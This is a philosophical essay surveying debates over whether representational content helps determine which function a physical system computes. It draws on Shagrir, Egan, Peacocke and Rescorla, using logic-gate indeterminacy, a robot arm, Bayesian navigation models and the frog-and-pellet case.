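In his 2010 article, Shagrir specifies the facts about the environment in terms of content. He writes that the "why" explains by showing that relations between cells are similar to mathematical relations between "the entities that these cells represent". Taken literally, this gives content a part in the explanation, since what the cells represent determines which similarity matters. In a later paper, Shagrir and Bechtel deny that content has any such part. Yet when they present the idea of mirroring, they describe representations in the brain as standing in for features of the world.

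The later position can be made consistent by replacing "represent" with a description of causes. The integrator's outputs drive the motor neurons that turn the eyes, and it has no such connection to a train or a bath. Causes alone do not quite settle whether the network mirrors the eyes or the head, because one might also say it mirrors the head: when the head turns, the network's input varies with the head's velocity, and the head's position is the integral of that velocity. But David Robinson, who did much of the early research on the system, proposed that the same network also serves the movements by which the eyes follow a moving target or jump to a new one. The eyes can make these movements while the head is still, so the mapping to the eyes holds in a wider range of cases. This is a reason to choose the eyes over the head that doesn't depend on the notions of accuracy or error.

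Some philosophers would say that a mapping chosen in this way gives the states their content. Artiga sets out the reasoning in *Understanding Structural Representations* (2024). A traveller finds her way by exploiting a structural match between a map and the land, and maps are representations if anything is. So if the brain exploits a similar match to perform its tasks, its states should count as representations too. Shagrir argued in *Structural representations and the brain* (2012) that computational work on eye movements posits representations of this kind. He is more cautious in his 2022 book, where he takes no position on whether mirroring is necessary or sufficient for representing, and defines modelling as mirroring and representing together.

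The key is a problem for a simple version of this argument, because people exploit the match between a key and its lock every day. But the integrator is more like a map than a key. Each steady pattern of activity in the network corresponds to one position of the eyes, and the distances between patterns correspond to the distances between positions. A key has no comparable use when its lock is absent, but in the dark the motor neurons take their signal from the current pattern, much as a traveller in fog relies on her map when she can't see the land.

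If this likeness is enough for content, Egan's ecological component already contains the facts that give the integrator's states their content, though she does not describe them that way. If content requires something more, the "why" explains how the eyes stay on target without it. On either view, the mathematical function is the same, and researchers found it because they knew what the signals coded. Shagrir argues separately that, besides helping researchers find a function, content sometimes determines which function a system computes.

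## Whether content decides which function is computed

Burge and Egan both assume that a visual system computes the same function in unfamiliar surroundings as in its usual ones. They disagree only about whether its new contents make a difference to the theory. Shagrir thinks they overlook the possibility that the function might change with the contents. A theorist can often describe one physical system as computing several different functions, which philosophers call computational indeterminacy. Shagrir argues that the contents of the system's states help determine which description is correct.

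### A gate that computes AND or OR

A logic gate is a circuit whose inputs and outputs stand for true or false. The output of an AND gate is true only if both inputs are true, and the output of an OR gate is true if at least one input is. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate whose inputs and output are either low voltages (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high voltages (1.0 to 1.5 volts). Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

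| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true (AND) | If low means true (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| low | high | low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| high | low | low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| high | high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |

Engineers usually let the higher voltage stand for true, but nothing in the circuit requires this. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave a version of this example in about 1950.

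Logicians call AND and OR duals, because each turns into the other when true and false are swapped. Some functions are their own duals, and the problem doesn't arise for gates that compute them. Negation is one of these functions, so Facchin's gate computes negation whichever of its two states stands for true.

Numbers can raise the same difficulty. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, consider a device that adds, so that its states for 2 and 3 cause its state for 5. If a theorist replaces each number x with 2ˣ, these states stand for 4, 8 and 32, and 4 × 8 is 32. This holds for any inputs, because 2ˣ × 2ʸ = 2ˣ⁺ʸ. The device therefore adds under one assignment of numbers and multiplies under the other. The user of a slide rule multiplies in this way, by laying two lengths end to end, which adds them, and reading off a product from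 a logarithmic scale.

The slide rule is harder for Egan to dismiss than Facchin's example of the US presidents, because addition and multiplication are both familiar functions, and either could explain what someone does with a slide rule.

### A device that adds or computes OR twice

In these examples, the theorist knows which physical states to count as the same and has to decide what they stand for. In *Content Computation and Externalism* (2001), Shagrir describes a device for which it is unclear which states to count as the same. It consists of two gates that receive the same pair of inputs, and each gate distinguishes low (under 2.5 volts), medium (2.5 to 5 volts) and high (over 5 volts) voltages.

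The output of gate A is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The output of gate B is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. A theorist who describes the device with only the digits 0 and 1 has to group the medium voltages with either the low or the high ones. The last two columns show the resulting digits, with the two inputs before the arrow and the outputs of gates A and B after it.

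| Input 1 | Input 2 | Gate A | Gate B | Divided at 5 volts | Divided at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 |
| low | medium | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 0, 1 → 1, 1 |
| low | high | medium | high | 0, 1 → 0, 1 | 0, 1 → 1, 1 |
| medium | low | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 1, 0 → 1, 1 |
| medium | medium | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
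| medium | high | medium | high | 0, 1 → 0, 1 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| high | low | medium | high | 1, 0 → 0, 1 | 1, 0 → 1, 1 |
| high | medium | medium | high | 1, 0 → 0, 1 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| high | high | high | medium | 1, 1 → 1, 0 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |

Dividing the voltages at 5 volts makes gate A an AND gate and gate B an exclusive-OR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Together the outputs form a two-digit binary number equal to the sum of the inputs, so 1 and 1 give 10, which is binary for two. Dividing at 2.5 volts makes both gates OR gates. The device then no longer adds, because 1 and 1 give 11, which is binary for three.

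Under both divisions, the input digits always determine the output digits. For example, when the theorist divides at 5 volts, four of the rows have inputs 0 and 0, and all four have outputs 0 and 0. A grouping that put low with high and left medium by itself would not meet this condition. Two low inputs make gate A's output low, while one low and one high input make it medium, so inputs of the same type would have outputs of different types.

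Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical object implements almost any program under some description. Many philosophers rejected this argument because it relies on contrived groupings of physical states. Shagrir needs only the weaker claim that some systems implement more than one structure, and the two-gate device does so under ordinary groupings.

In Egan's terms, the AND/OR gate leaves the interpretation function open, and the two-gate device leaves the realization function open. The difference matters for her 1992 argument, which relied on the fact that any realization function fitting a system also fits its duplicate. Two copies of Shagrir's device do share both groupings, but that doesn't determine which grouping a theorist should use to explain what either copy does.

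### From many structures to content

Shagrir's argument has four steps:

1. A physical system can implement several formal structures at the same time.
2. Its computational identity is the structure that underlies the task it is performing, and not the whole collection.
3. Something must therefore select that structure from the others.
4. The content of the system's states does this, at least in part.

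To defend the claim about tasks, Shagrir imagines two people, Mary and Paul, whose visual systems recover depth from disparity using the same formal structure. One of Mary's neurons also distinguishes a third level of activity, so her visual system implements an additional structure that Paul's does not. A theory of vision should still describe the two alike. If it had to classify people by every structure their brains implement, tiny physical differences could put any two people in different classes, and the theory would no longer generalise. Egan has reason to accept this, since she defends her own way of classifying states on the grounds that it is general.

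Shagrir denies that this makes computation depend on an observer's interests. Scientists can choose whether to study how Mary sees depth, but she sees it regardless of their choice, and only some of the structures in her brain explain how she does.

Shagrir arrives at content mainly by elimination. Voltages or firing rates fit several structures, so they cannot determine which one is computed. He argues that the mechanisms that carry signals into the system make no difference either, since an engineer could replace them with others that deliver the same information. That leaves features of the environment, or of conscious experience, that correspond to the system's internal states. He thinks these are the features people associate with content.

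Shagrir also describes how content could select the function. Suppose low and medium activity in a cell both go with green objects, and high activity goes with red ones. The theorist should then group medium with low. If medium activity went with red objects, it would belong with high. Swapping green and red for apples and oranges would change neither grouping, because the grouping depends only on which states share a content and which differ. Shagrir calls this pattern of shared and differing contents "formal content". Egan asked him privately why it should count as content, and he answered that it consists of structural relations among the objects that the states represent.

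Shagrir agrees with Burge that content affects what a system computes, but thinks Burge was wrong to assume that the formal structure stays the same when the environment changes, and wrong to treat specific contents, such as being green, as part of the computational description. If a crack replaces a shadow and the grouping of states does not change, Shagrir agrees with Egan that the computation is the same. He says the same about the visex and the audex, provided that one structure underlies both tasks. Burge would be right only about cases in which the new environment requires a different structure. For such cases to refute individualism, content would also have to depend on the environment, which Shagrir does not try to prove.

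Shagrir finds support in Marr's advice to study the problem before the mechanism. He thinks Marr gave it because neurons implement too many algorithms for anyone to identify the right one from the neurons alone. But Marr's stated reason was that people understand an algorithm more easily by studying the problem it solves than by examining the hardware. This could be true even if every mechanism implemented only one algorithm, so the advice is weak evidence that Marr was thinking of indeterminacy.

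The elimination is the weakest part of the argument. In his 2001 examples, Shagrir assumes that a state's content is whatever it reliably varies with, so a fact about which objects correlate with medium activity is also a fact about content. Egan does not share this assumption, so she could use the correlations in her ecological component to select the grouping and still keep content out of the theory. To rule this out, Shagrir would need a case in which the grouping based on content differs from the one based on correlation.

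In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) argue that because one physical state can realize several formal structures, mental content can be causally relevant even though the computation is not sensitive to it. Shagrir accepts that circuits do not respond to meanings, but he and Harbecke reject some philosophers' inference that content therefore has no causal relevance.

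### The robot arm

In January 2026, Shagrir challenged Egan with the example of a robot arm. A gate, S, connects two touch sensors on the arm's grasping surface to the mechanism that moves the arm. The output of S is low if both inputs are low, and high otherwise.

An engineer can wire the arm in two ways. In the high wiring, a sensor sends a high voltage when touched, and a high output moves the arm. In the low wiring, a sensor sends a low voltage when touched, and a low output moves the arm.

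| Touch | High wiring | Arm | Low wiring | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither side | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |
| left only | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | still |
| right only | low, high → high | moves | high, low → high | still |
| both sides | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |

S is the same physical gate in both arms, but the OR function explains why an arm with the high wiring moves when something touches either side, while the AND function explains why an arm with the low wiring moves only when something touches both. Shagrir's explanation is that the voltages have different contents. In the high wiring, a high input represents pressure on one side and a high output represents pressure on at least one side. In the low wiring, a low input represents pressure on one side and a low output represents pressure on both.

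Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference between the arms is causal, not semantic. How S reacts to its inputs is an internal fact about S, and the relevant external facts are which voltages it receives and what they cause. She says one can interpret S as "an OR-gate under certain input voltages, and an AND-gate under others". She thinks that once a theorist has specified how S behaves under different voltages, its computational description is complete.

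That last claim is hard to defend. S's responses to voltages fill a table with four rows, and the table is the same for both arms. In both, S gives a high output when it receives one high and one low voltage. With the high wiring, one touch is then enough to move the arm, as OR requires, but with the low wiring it isn't, as AND requires. The voltage table therefore can't be what makes S an OR gate in one arm and an AND gate in the other.

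Egan's claim that the external facts are causal is stronger. A theorist could count an input as true if it has the voltage a sensor sends when touched, and an output as true if it has the voltage that moves the arm. Under this rule, S is an OR gate in the high wiring and an AND gate in the low wiring, and the theorist doesn't have to say what any voltage represents.

Shagrir could object that the rule depends on a decision to count touch and movement as true. If the theorist counted the absence of each as true instead, S would become an AND gate in the high wiring, because the arm stays still only when nothing touches the left side and nothing touches the right.

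However, content doesn't settle this decision either. In the high wiring, a low input represents the absence of pressure just as a high input represents its presence, and these contents give no reason to call one input true rather than the other. The decision may not matter much, because "the arm moves if and only if something touches either side" and "the arm stays still if and only if nothing touches either side" state the same fact. A theorist can use either convention, as long as she uses the same one for both arms.

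In this example, the wiring picks out a function about as well as content does. But S is physically the same in both arms, so if the wiring determines what S computes, a component's function depends on what surrounds it. This is a problem for Egan, who could no longer conclude that the visex and the audex compute the same function just because they are physically identical, and would have to look at how each is connected.

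She could reply that the computing system is the whole arm, including its sensors, and that the two arms are not duplicates. That would restore the link between physical structure and function. But it would treat the gate as part of a larger system, which is how Davies wanted to treat the visex.

### Identities neutral between AND and OR

Another response is to deny that a computational theory has to choose between AND and OR. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, accepts that nobody can tell which logical function a gate computes before assigning content to its voltages. He concludes that logical functions are not part of a gate's computational identity, which consists only of its pattern of voltages.

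Dewhurst compares two gates that work with 0 and 5 volts. The first gives 5 volts only if both inputs are 5 volts, and the second gives 5 volts if at least one input is. Without further information, either could be the AND gate. But if one input is 0 volts and the other is 5, the first gate produces 0 volts and the second produces 5, and Dewhurst thinks this difference is enough to individuate them. By the same reasoning, the nine rows of voltages in Shagrir's two-gate device fully specify its computational identity, and the versions with 0s and 1s are only ways of using it.

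Dewhurst admits that his view has odd consequences. Someone could use either Shagrir's device or one whose gates distinguish only two voltage ranges to add. On Dewhurst's view, the two devices share an algorithm but are not computationally equivalent. Since no two physical systems are exactly alike, his view also risks implying that no two are ever equivalent. He suggests that experts can say which differences are relevant, as they do when they compare two people's hearts and blood vessels.

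Fresco and colleagues object that an AND gate working between 0 and 10 volts would not compute the same function as one working between 50 and 100 volts, nor would an electrical gate compute the same function as a hydraulic one. As Shagrir explains in his 2022 book, Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids this result by replacing the voltages with bare labels such as A, B and C, so that devices with the same pattern of labels have the same identity, whatever their parts. A device with three labels is still never equivalent to one with two, which he thinks is correct because the richer device can do more. Shagrir also lists Colin Klein among the philosophers who leave the interpretation function out of computational theories.

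The explanation that a single gate computes either AND or OR still predicts the gate's behaviour. Fresco and colleagues grant this, but they find the explanation less informative than naming one function and worry that it would end research too early. They recommend looking at neighbouring structures for facts that favour one of the functions, and give as an example research by Gabbiani and colleagues on a neuron that helps to produce the locust's escape behaviour.

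Neutrality would be a bigger problem for Egan, because her function-theoretic explanations work by identifying a function that mathematicians already understand, such as subtraction. A nine-row table of As, Bs and Cs is not such a function, and if the theory consisted only of that table, "addition" would be one of several optional descriptions of the device. Shagrir points out that mathematical content would then be a gloss, just as Egan thinks cognitive content is. He adds that scientists explain how a system detects edges or controls the eyes by naming a function, without checking whether the system's parts could support a finer description.

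### Biological function and environment

Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that a system's surroundings can help determine what it computes, but he denies that content does. In *Computation without Representation*, he says that people may assign meanings to computations, but that computations are individuated by their functional properties, in the biological or engineering sense of "functional" rather than the mathematical one. The relevant surroundings may extend only as far as the sense receptors and muscles in an animal, or the keyboard and display in a computer.

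This works well for the robot arm, where the sensors and the motor distinguish the two wirings. Shagrir replies with a harder case, in which a gate that distinguishes three voltages, like gate A in his device, controls an arm. The arm stays still when the output is low, moves a little when it is medium, and moves a lot when it is high. The gate computes AND if only large movements count as movement, and OR if small ones count too. We cannot tell from the muscles or motors which description is right.

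A theorist might look further into the environment and conclude that only large movements let the arm reach apples, but small movements might let it reach small apples. Shagrir claims only that nobody has shown how facts about the environment would settle the question in every case without relying on content.

Shagrir reports that Nir Fresco, Marc Artiga and Marty Wolf took up this approach in 2025 and appealed to environmental facts. This might work as follows for a gate like gate A that controls a clam's shell, where low, medium and high outputs leave the shell closed, half open and wide open. If natural selection favoured the circuit because a half-open shell already lets the clam feed, medium belongs with high and the gate computes OR. If the clam can feed only with its shell wide open, and selection favoured the circuit for opening it that far, medium belongs with low and the gate computes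 AND. Even if a half-open shell let in a little food by accident, this would matter only if it helped to explain why the circuit survived.

In his 2022 book, Shagrir answers functional accounts in general with a dilemma. If the facts about function always select the same structure as the contents do, he thinks those facts explain what having the contents consists in, and content still individuates computations. If they sometimes select a different structure, he thinks scientists would identify the computation by the contents. In his example, a gate's medium and high outputs represent oranges and its low outputs represent apples, but only high outputs move an arm. AND explains how the gate moves the arm, but an explanation of how it sorts fruit has to use OR, whatever the arm does.

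The fruit example shows that the right function depends on what one is trying to explain, but it is weaker evidence that content selects the function. A theorist can describe the sorting by saying that the output is medium or high when the fruit is an orange and low when it is an apple. Egan already allows correlations of this kind in the theory, and this one favours the same grouping as the content does. The other half of the dilemma won't persuade her either, because she denies that correlations are enough to give a state its content.

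Egan could use biological function or the environment in this way to keep what visual states represent out of the theory, but she would have to give up her claim that a device computes the same function in any environment. If how the clam feeds determines whether its circuit computes AND or OR, two physically identical circuits with different histories can compute different functions. The division that Shagrir and Bechtel found in Marr would also be less sharp, since facts that belong to the "why" would help determine the "what".

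### Labels and explanatory purposes

Curtis-Trudel argues in *The Determinacy of Computation* that a system has a unique computational identity once a theorist has fixed a scheme for labelling its states. Shagrir's two-gate device adds under a scheme that divides the voltages at 5 volts, but not under one that divides them at 2.5 volts. On this view, the question of which function the device computes apart from any scheme has no answer. Curtis-Trudel holds that this fits computational practice and does not undermine computational explanations.

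Someone must still choose the scheme, and a natural suggestion is that the choice depends on what a scientist wants to explain. Papayannopoulos and colleagues attribute such a view to Egan, citing her 2012 work. It would suit her account of representation, in which theorists choose contents partly for their usefulness. But Shagrir, a co-author of that paper, doubts that such views are realist enough for what Egan says about computation in her 2025 book. Coelho Mollo argues more generally, in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, that they either collapse into accounts that do not depend on perspective or make physical computation implausible.

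The worry about realism is easy to exaggerate, because the function a device computes can depend on labels and still be a matter of fact. Whether a town lies to the north depends on where one starts, but given a starting point, it is a fact of geography. Similarly, once labels assign numbers to the device's states, its causal structure settles whether it adds, and a theorist who says it multiplies the two digits is wrong. Egan could accept this and remain a realist about the causal structure. But she would have to give up her view that a computational state has its mathematical content essentially, because the state would have that content only relative to a labelling scheme.

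Her comparison of computational structures with written texts fits this result, perhaps better than she intended. The letters "pain" spell an English word for suffering and a French word for bread. The marks are real, and they spell a definite word once the language is given, but they do not determine which language it is. A reader can usually find out who wrote a text and for whom. A brain has no author, so a theorist has to look instead at how its parts are connected, what they evolved to do, or what their states represent.

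## Views on which computations are defined over contents

On Shagrir's view, content determines which function a system computes, but he then describes the computation much as Egan does, without saying what in the world the states represent. Christopher Peacocke and Michael Rescorla think this leaves out part of some computations. They hold that a theory can describe a visual system as computing a box's size from its distance, where the system's states represent that size and distance. Peacocke calls such descriptions content-involving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that philosophers who hold this view don't usually extend it to all computation. If a simple machine tells its symbols apart by their shapes, a theorist can describe it without mentioning content.

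### One estimate described twice

The encyclopedia's example is estimating size from depth. Suppose a box is 5 metres away and spans an angle of 0.1 radians (nearly 6 degrees) at the eye. For small angles, an object's height is roughly its distance times the angle in radians, so the box is about half a metre tall.

| | With contents | Without contents |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier state | represents the box as 5 metres away | 5 |
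| Signal from the retina | an image spanning 0.1 radians | 0.1 |
| Resulting state | represents the box as 0.5 metres tall | 0.5 |

The right-hand column describes a multiplication, so it would also be true of a device that multiplied a speed of 5 metres per second by a time of 0.1 seconds to find how far something had moved. The middle column is true only of a system that represents distances and sizes.

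Peacocke (1999), in *Computation as Involving Content*, argues that only content-involving explanations can answer certain "how" questions, support counterfactuals about content, and have the generality characteristic of psychology. For example, part of how a viewer came to see a box as half a metre tall is that she saw it as 5 metres away. Had she seen it as 10 metres away, she would have seen it as a metre tall. More generally, for the same image, the farther away something looks, the larger it looks. This applies whether the viewer gets the distance from disparity or from the way the image shifts as she moves. It also applies to afterimages. The patch left by a bright lamp looks larger against a distant wall than against a near one, though it covers the same area of the retina.

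The main argument for putting content into the computational description runs roughly as follows.

1. A theory of vision has to explain a relation between a perceiver and the world, such as her seeing a box as half a metre tall.
2. A formal description of her internal states does not explain this relation by itself, because it could also be true of a system that does not stand in that relation to anything.
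3. Theories of vision state their generalizations in terms of what perceivers represent, as in the rule about distance and size.
4. So content belongs to the computational description.

Egan agrees that a theorist needs content to show that a formally described process amounts to seeing, and she can grant that scientists state rules about how large things look. But she holds that these rules belong to the gloss, and the third premise supports the conclusion only if they belong to the theory itself. Peacocke thinks they do, because the theory would otherwise fail to explain what it set out to explain.

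### Means and ends

Peacocke first made this charge in "Content, Computation and Externalism" (1994), which has the same title as Shagrir's 2001 paper. In a passage that Egan quotes, Peacocke wrote that if computation were non-semantic, there would be "a massive mismatch between means and ends" in much of psychology. A computational explanation would show how one non-semantic state leads to another. The second state may be the basis of a viewer's seeing a box as half a metre tall, but the explanation would not show why she sees it as that size.

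In 1992 Egan suggested that a theorist could supplement the formal theory with assumptions about the normal environment. Peacocke replied that this might explain how an organism interacts with its surroundings, but he wanted an explanation of why it is in states whose identity involves those surroundings. In 1999 Egan answered that science need not preserve the way people classify mental states before they have a theory. She argued that nobody would require physics to keep the categories of folk physics, and she borrowed Chomsky's term "methodological dualism" for holding the study of the mind to a different standard.

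This answer only partly succeeds. A science may drop a category that turns out to be confused, as chemists dropped phlogiston, but Egan doesn't think that seeing a box as half a metre tall is a confused idea. She wants computational theories to help explain it.

A better defence is that an explanation can have two parts. To explain why a piece of paper is a genuine banknote, one can describe how a press printed it and add that a central bank authorised the printing. The description of the press doesn't have to mention money. Similarly, a formal theory could explain why the viewer is in a certain state, and facts about her surroundings could explain why that state represents half a metre. But Egan can't use this defence as it stands, because she denies that facts about the environment are enough to give a state its content.

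Peacocke's demand also needs a limit, because he can't require every step to begin from something with content. Egan takes him to be among those who hold that only states with content can explain states with content. But Burge and Rescorla both deny that the visual system represents the stimulation of the retina, so on their view the earliest perceptual representations arise from something without content. Peacocke can still say that a theorist has to mention the content of the result to describe this step fully.

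Egan also complained that Peacocke never properly explained what a content-involving algorithm is. The complaint is more pressing because philosophers usually take Turing machines, which are standard models of computation, to be free of content. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a possible answer, which Rescorla has defended. The table specifies which symbol to write in response to each symbol read, but the formalism arguably doesn't specify what makes two marks the same symbol. A theorist could therefore classify symbols by what they stand for without changing the rules.

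Peacocke thinks his points apply to Turing machines too. A machine might double the length of any row of strokes, turning three strokes into six. If a row of *n* strokes stands for the number *n*, the machine doubles numbers. Some textbooks use *n* + 1 strokes for *n*, so that zero has its own mark. Under that convention the same machine doubles a number and adds one, taking 2 to 5. One can't explain how the machine doubles numbers without saying what the strokes stand for.

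The example counts against the view that computational descriptions are purely formal. Egan no longer holds that view, since her theory assigns numbers to a system's states. But the example still means that she can't exclude sizes and distances merely because the machine's rules don't mention them, since the rules don't mention numbers either.

### Rescorla on Bayesian models

Peacocke's argument is about computational explanation in general, while Rescorla's, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, is based on a particular family of scientific theories that treat perception as reasoning under uncertainty. In these theories, the system begins with a prior, which assigns degrees of confidence to hypotheses about the world. It combines the prior with sensory evidence to reach a posterior, its revised degrees of confidence, and then selects an estimate.

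One of his main examples is a 2018 model of navigation by Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues. People who track their position from their own movement often go past their target. The model explains this with a prior that favours slow speeds, which makes people underestimate how far they have gone.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 4, and the senses indicate a speed of 2 metres per second with a variance of 1. Combining them gives an estimate of

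2 × 4/(4 + 1) = 1.6 metres per second.

If the target is 8 metres away, the walker stops after 5 seconds, having gone 10 metres at her true speed of 2 metres per second. If the evidence is worse, with a variance of 4, her estimated speed falls to 1 metre per second and she walks 16 metres. The published model likewise explains why people overshoot more when there is less information in the optic flow, the streaming of the visual image as one moves.

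Rescorla finds content both in what this model explains and in how it explains it. A walker can overshoot a place only if she was trying to reach it, so the behaviour involves a goal. The prior is a set of attitudes to hypotheses about speed. The bell curve that describes it could equally describe expectations about size, so a scientist can identify the prior only by saying what the hypotheses are about.

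Rescorla is less definite about whether the degrees of confidence attach to sets of possible worlds, sets of speeds, or sets of mental representations of speed, though he leans towards the last. Any of these would make the prior representational, but an account of computing over contents is incomplete until it specifies what the computation operates on.

Egan thinks Bayesian models specify a function from inputs to outputs without committing anyone to internal states. Rescorla replies that priors and posteriors come between the stimulus and the estimate, and that they explain why estimates change with experience. In a 2011 study by Petzschner and Glasauer, for example, people's estimates of distance shifted towards the average of the distances in the experiment, although they received feedback only in a few training trials. Rescorla explains the shift by proposing that their priors had adjusted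 to the distances they met.

This is a good reason to take the internal states seriously, but it makes the models less directly relevant to Marr's top level, because the steps between input and output belong to the middle level. Someone could agree with Rescorla that those steps involve content and still hold that the top level specifies only a function. Rescorla's stronger evidence about the top level is that modelers also describe the outputs as estimates of sizes and speeds.

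### Metres and feet

Rescorla also argues that the numbers in these models depend on a choice of units. Two metres per second is about 6.56 feet per second, so a scientist who changes units has to describe the same estimate with a different number and the same prior with a different curve, even though nothing in the walker has changed. Rescorla concludes that the explanation lies in the speed the walker represents, and that the number "explains nothing".

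Egan found this puzzling, and compared it to thinking that anyone who says a device adds must believe it represents numbers in base ten. The comparison doesn't answer Rescorla, because changing the base changes only how a number is written, whereas switching from metres to feet gives a different number for the same length.

A better reply is that some of the mathematics stays the same when the units change. In the simplified model, the estimate is four fifths of the speed the senses indicate, whether speed is measured in metres or feet per second. This ratio explains why the walker goes a quarter farther than she intended. Rescorla is right that the number 1.6 has no special standing, but it doesn't follow that mathematical descriptions explain nothing.

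The ratio explains the overshoot only if one also knows that the state concerns speed. Egan could use her ecological component to add that the state normally correlates with the walker's speed. But with evidence of the usual quality, the state that Rescorla describes as an estimate of 1.6 regularly occurs at a speed of 2, so the correlation alone gives no reason to call it an underestimate.

Egan could say that walking 10 metres puts the system into a state that matches the one produced by a target 8 metres away, and that worse optic flow widens the gap between the two distances. This account would predict where the walker stops and trace the cause to the processing of motion. But it would leave out that the walker is mistaken about how far she has gone, which Rescorla thinks is part of what the science explains.

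### Can meaning make a difference to a physical process?

The usual objection to content-involving computation is that a physical process responds to a symbol's form, not its meaning. Jerry Fodor held that computation is formal in this sense, and most defenders of the classical computational theory of mind agree. In *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, Schweizer goes further, arguing that anyone who accepts the computational theory has strong grounds for rejecting the view that representational content is what distinguishes minds from other systems.

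The objection is easiest to see in neurons. Rescorla describes one proposal for how they might encode an estimate. Each neuron in a group fires most at a preferred value, and the estimate is the average of these values, weighted by how often each neuron fires. If three neurons prefer speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second and fire 6, 2 and 2 times, the estimate is 1.6 metres per second. The cells that receive these signals would respond in the same way if the signals represented the size of a box. Content then seems to play no causal role, and the encyclopedia compares it to the shadow of a moving car. The shadow's positions follow a regular pattern, but its position at one moment doesn't cause its position at the next.

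In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla uses an interventionist theory of causation and rejects the view that digital computation is the manipulation of formal syntax. The general idea, as Rescorla (2018) puts it in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, is that psychology explains an outcome by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered various factors, including psychological states.

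The three neurons show how the reply could work. Suppose an experimenter changes their firing from 6, 2 and 2 to 2, 6 and 2. The estimate rises to 2 metres per second, and the walker stops at the target after 4 seconds. If the experimenter instead changes the firing to 5, 4 and 1, the estimate remains 1.6 and the walker overshoots as before. So where she stops depends on the speed the neurons represent, not on the exact pattern of firing. The shadow fails this kind of test, because briefly removing it with a lamp would not change where it falls later.

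An opponent can propose a different intervention, which changes what the firing represents without changing the firing itself. If the same neurons had developed in a creature whose surroundings gave them a different content, they would still send the same signals to its muscles. Rescorla can accept this, because a claim about what would happen if the walker represented a different speed can be true even though an experimenter would have to change her neurons to make her represent it.

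The reply defends content against the charge that only neurons matter, but is less effective against Egan. The weighted average also rises from 1.6 to 2 in the first experiment and stays the same in the second. A mathematical description that groups firing patterns by their average therefore supports the same predictions about where the walker stops. To show that content explains more, Rescorla has to return to outcomes that the average alone does not describe, such as being mistaken about a distance.

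### How the view differs from Burge's and Shagrir's

The encyclopedia lists Burge, Peacocke and Shagrir together as defenders of content-involving computation, but they don't all make the same claim. Burge's 1986 argument concerns how psychology classifies perceptual states, while Peacocke's claim is about the computations themselves. One can accept Burge's argument and still think that the underlying computations are formal, as Fodor did in his later work. He held that formal mechanisms implement psychological laws stated in terms of wide content.

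By 2010 Burge had moved close to Peacocke on this question. Peacocke allows that a formal description of the same process may be true at another level, but Burge doubts that the science of perception has much use for one. He thinks it needs descriptions of what perceivers represent and of neurons, and he sees little sign of a formal description in between.

Peacocke's view differs from Shagrir's on the device that multiplies a speed by a time. Suppose this device has the same formal structure as the system that estimates the size of the box, and that structure underlies the task in both. Shagrir would then say that they perform the same computation, as he says the visex and the audex do. On Peacocke's view, a content-involving description distinguishes them, since one computes a size and the other a distance travelled. Shagrir's case for content also depends on physical systems implementing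 more than one structure, whereas Peacocke's would be unaffected if every system implemented exactly one.

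## Whether attributing content is a matter of fact or of usefulness

Vision scientists say that visual states represent sizes and speeds, and Peacocke and Rescorla take these statements literally. Egan assigns them to the gloss, but she thinks scientists are right to keep making them, so she has to explain what the gloss is for. She also holds that a theorist's purposes help to determine which content a state has. Her critics reply that facts about the brain and its surroundings alone determine the content.

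### What the gloss is for

A formula for filtering light doesn't obviously explain how we see what is where, which is what people want to know. Egan, in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* (2018), calls content the "connective tissue" between the theory and that everyday question. Marr could have given the resulting structure an arbitrary name, such as "internal structure #17". Because he called it an edge, readers can understand what it contributes to seeing a scene.

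A gloss also singles out one link in a chain of causes. When someone sees a cat, light from the cat forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern causes brain activity that normally occurs with both the cat and the pattern. A theorist who wants to explain how people deal with cats will say the activity represents a cat. At an early stage of vision, where the possible causes in the scene are too varied to list conveniently, the theorist may choose a cause closer to the eye. Egan's example is Marr's zero-crossings, which she takes to represent sharp changes in the image.

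A gloss also lets a theorist call some runs of a process mistaken. Egan's example is an Ames room, a distorted room that looks rectangular from one spot. The visual system computes its usual functions there, so the viewer's misjudgement counts as an error only under the gloss.

Content can also guide research as a temporary label. Scientists can speak of recovering "shape from shading" before they have a theory of how the visual system does it, and the phrase helps them decide what to look for.

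Theorists still cannot attribute whatever content they like. Egan says that a system's states could represent the Dow Jones index only if they tracked the market, which would almost certainly require a causal connection. She claims that such facts narrow the choice of content without determining it.

### A frog and a pellet

A frog darts out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. Outdoors this is usually a fly, but in a laboratory a frog will also snap at an air-gun pellet. Philosophers have proposed at least three contents for the neural state that triggers the tongue: a fly, frog food, and a small dark moving thing. When the state counts as correct depends on which of these contents it has.

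| What happens | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly passes | correct | correct | correct |
| A pellet rolls past | mistaken | mistaken | correct |
| A small edible beetle passes | mistaken | correct | correct |
| A poisonous fly passes | correct | mistaken | correct |
| An electrode triggers the state when nothing is there | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

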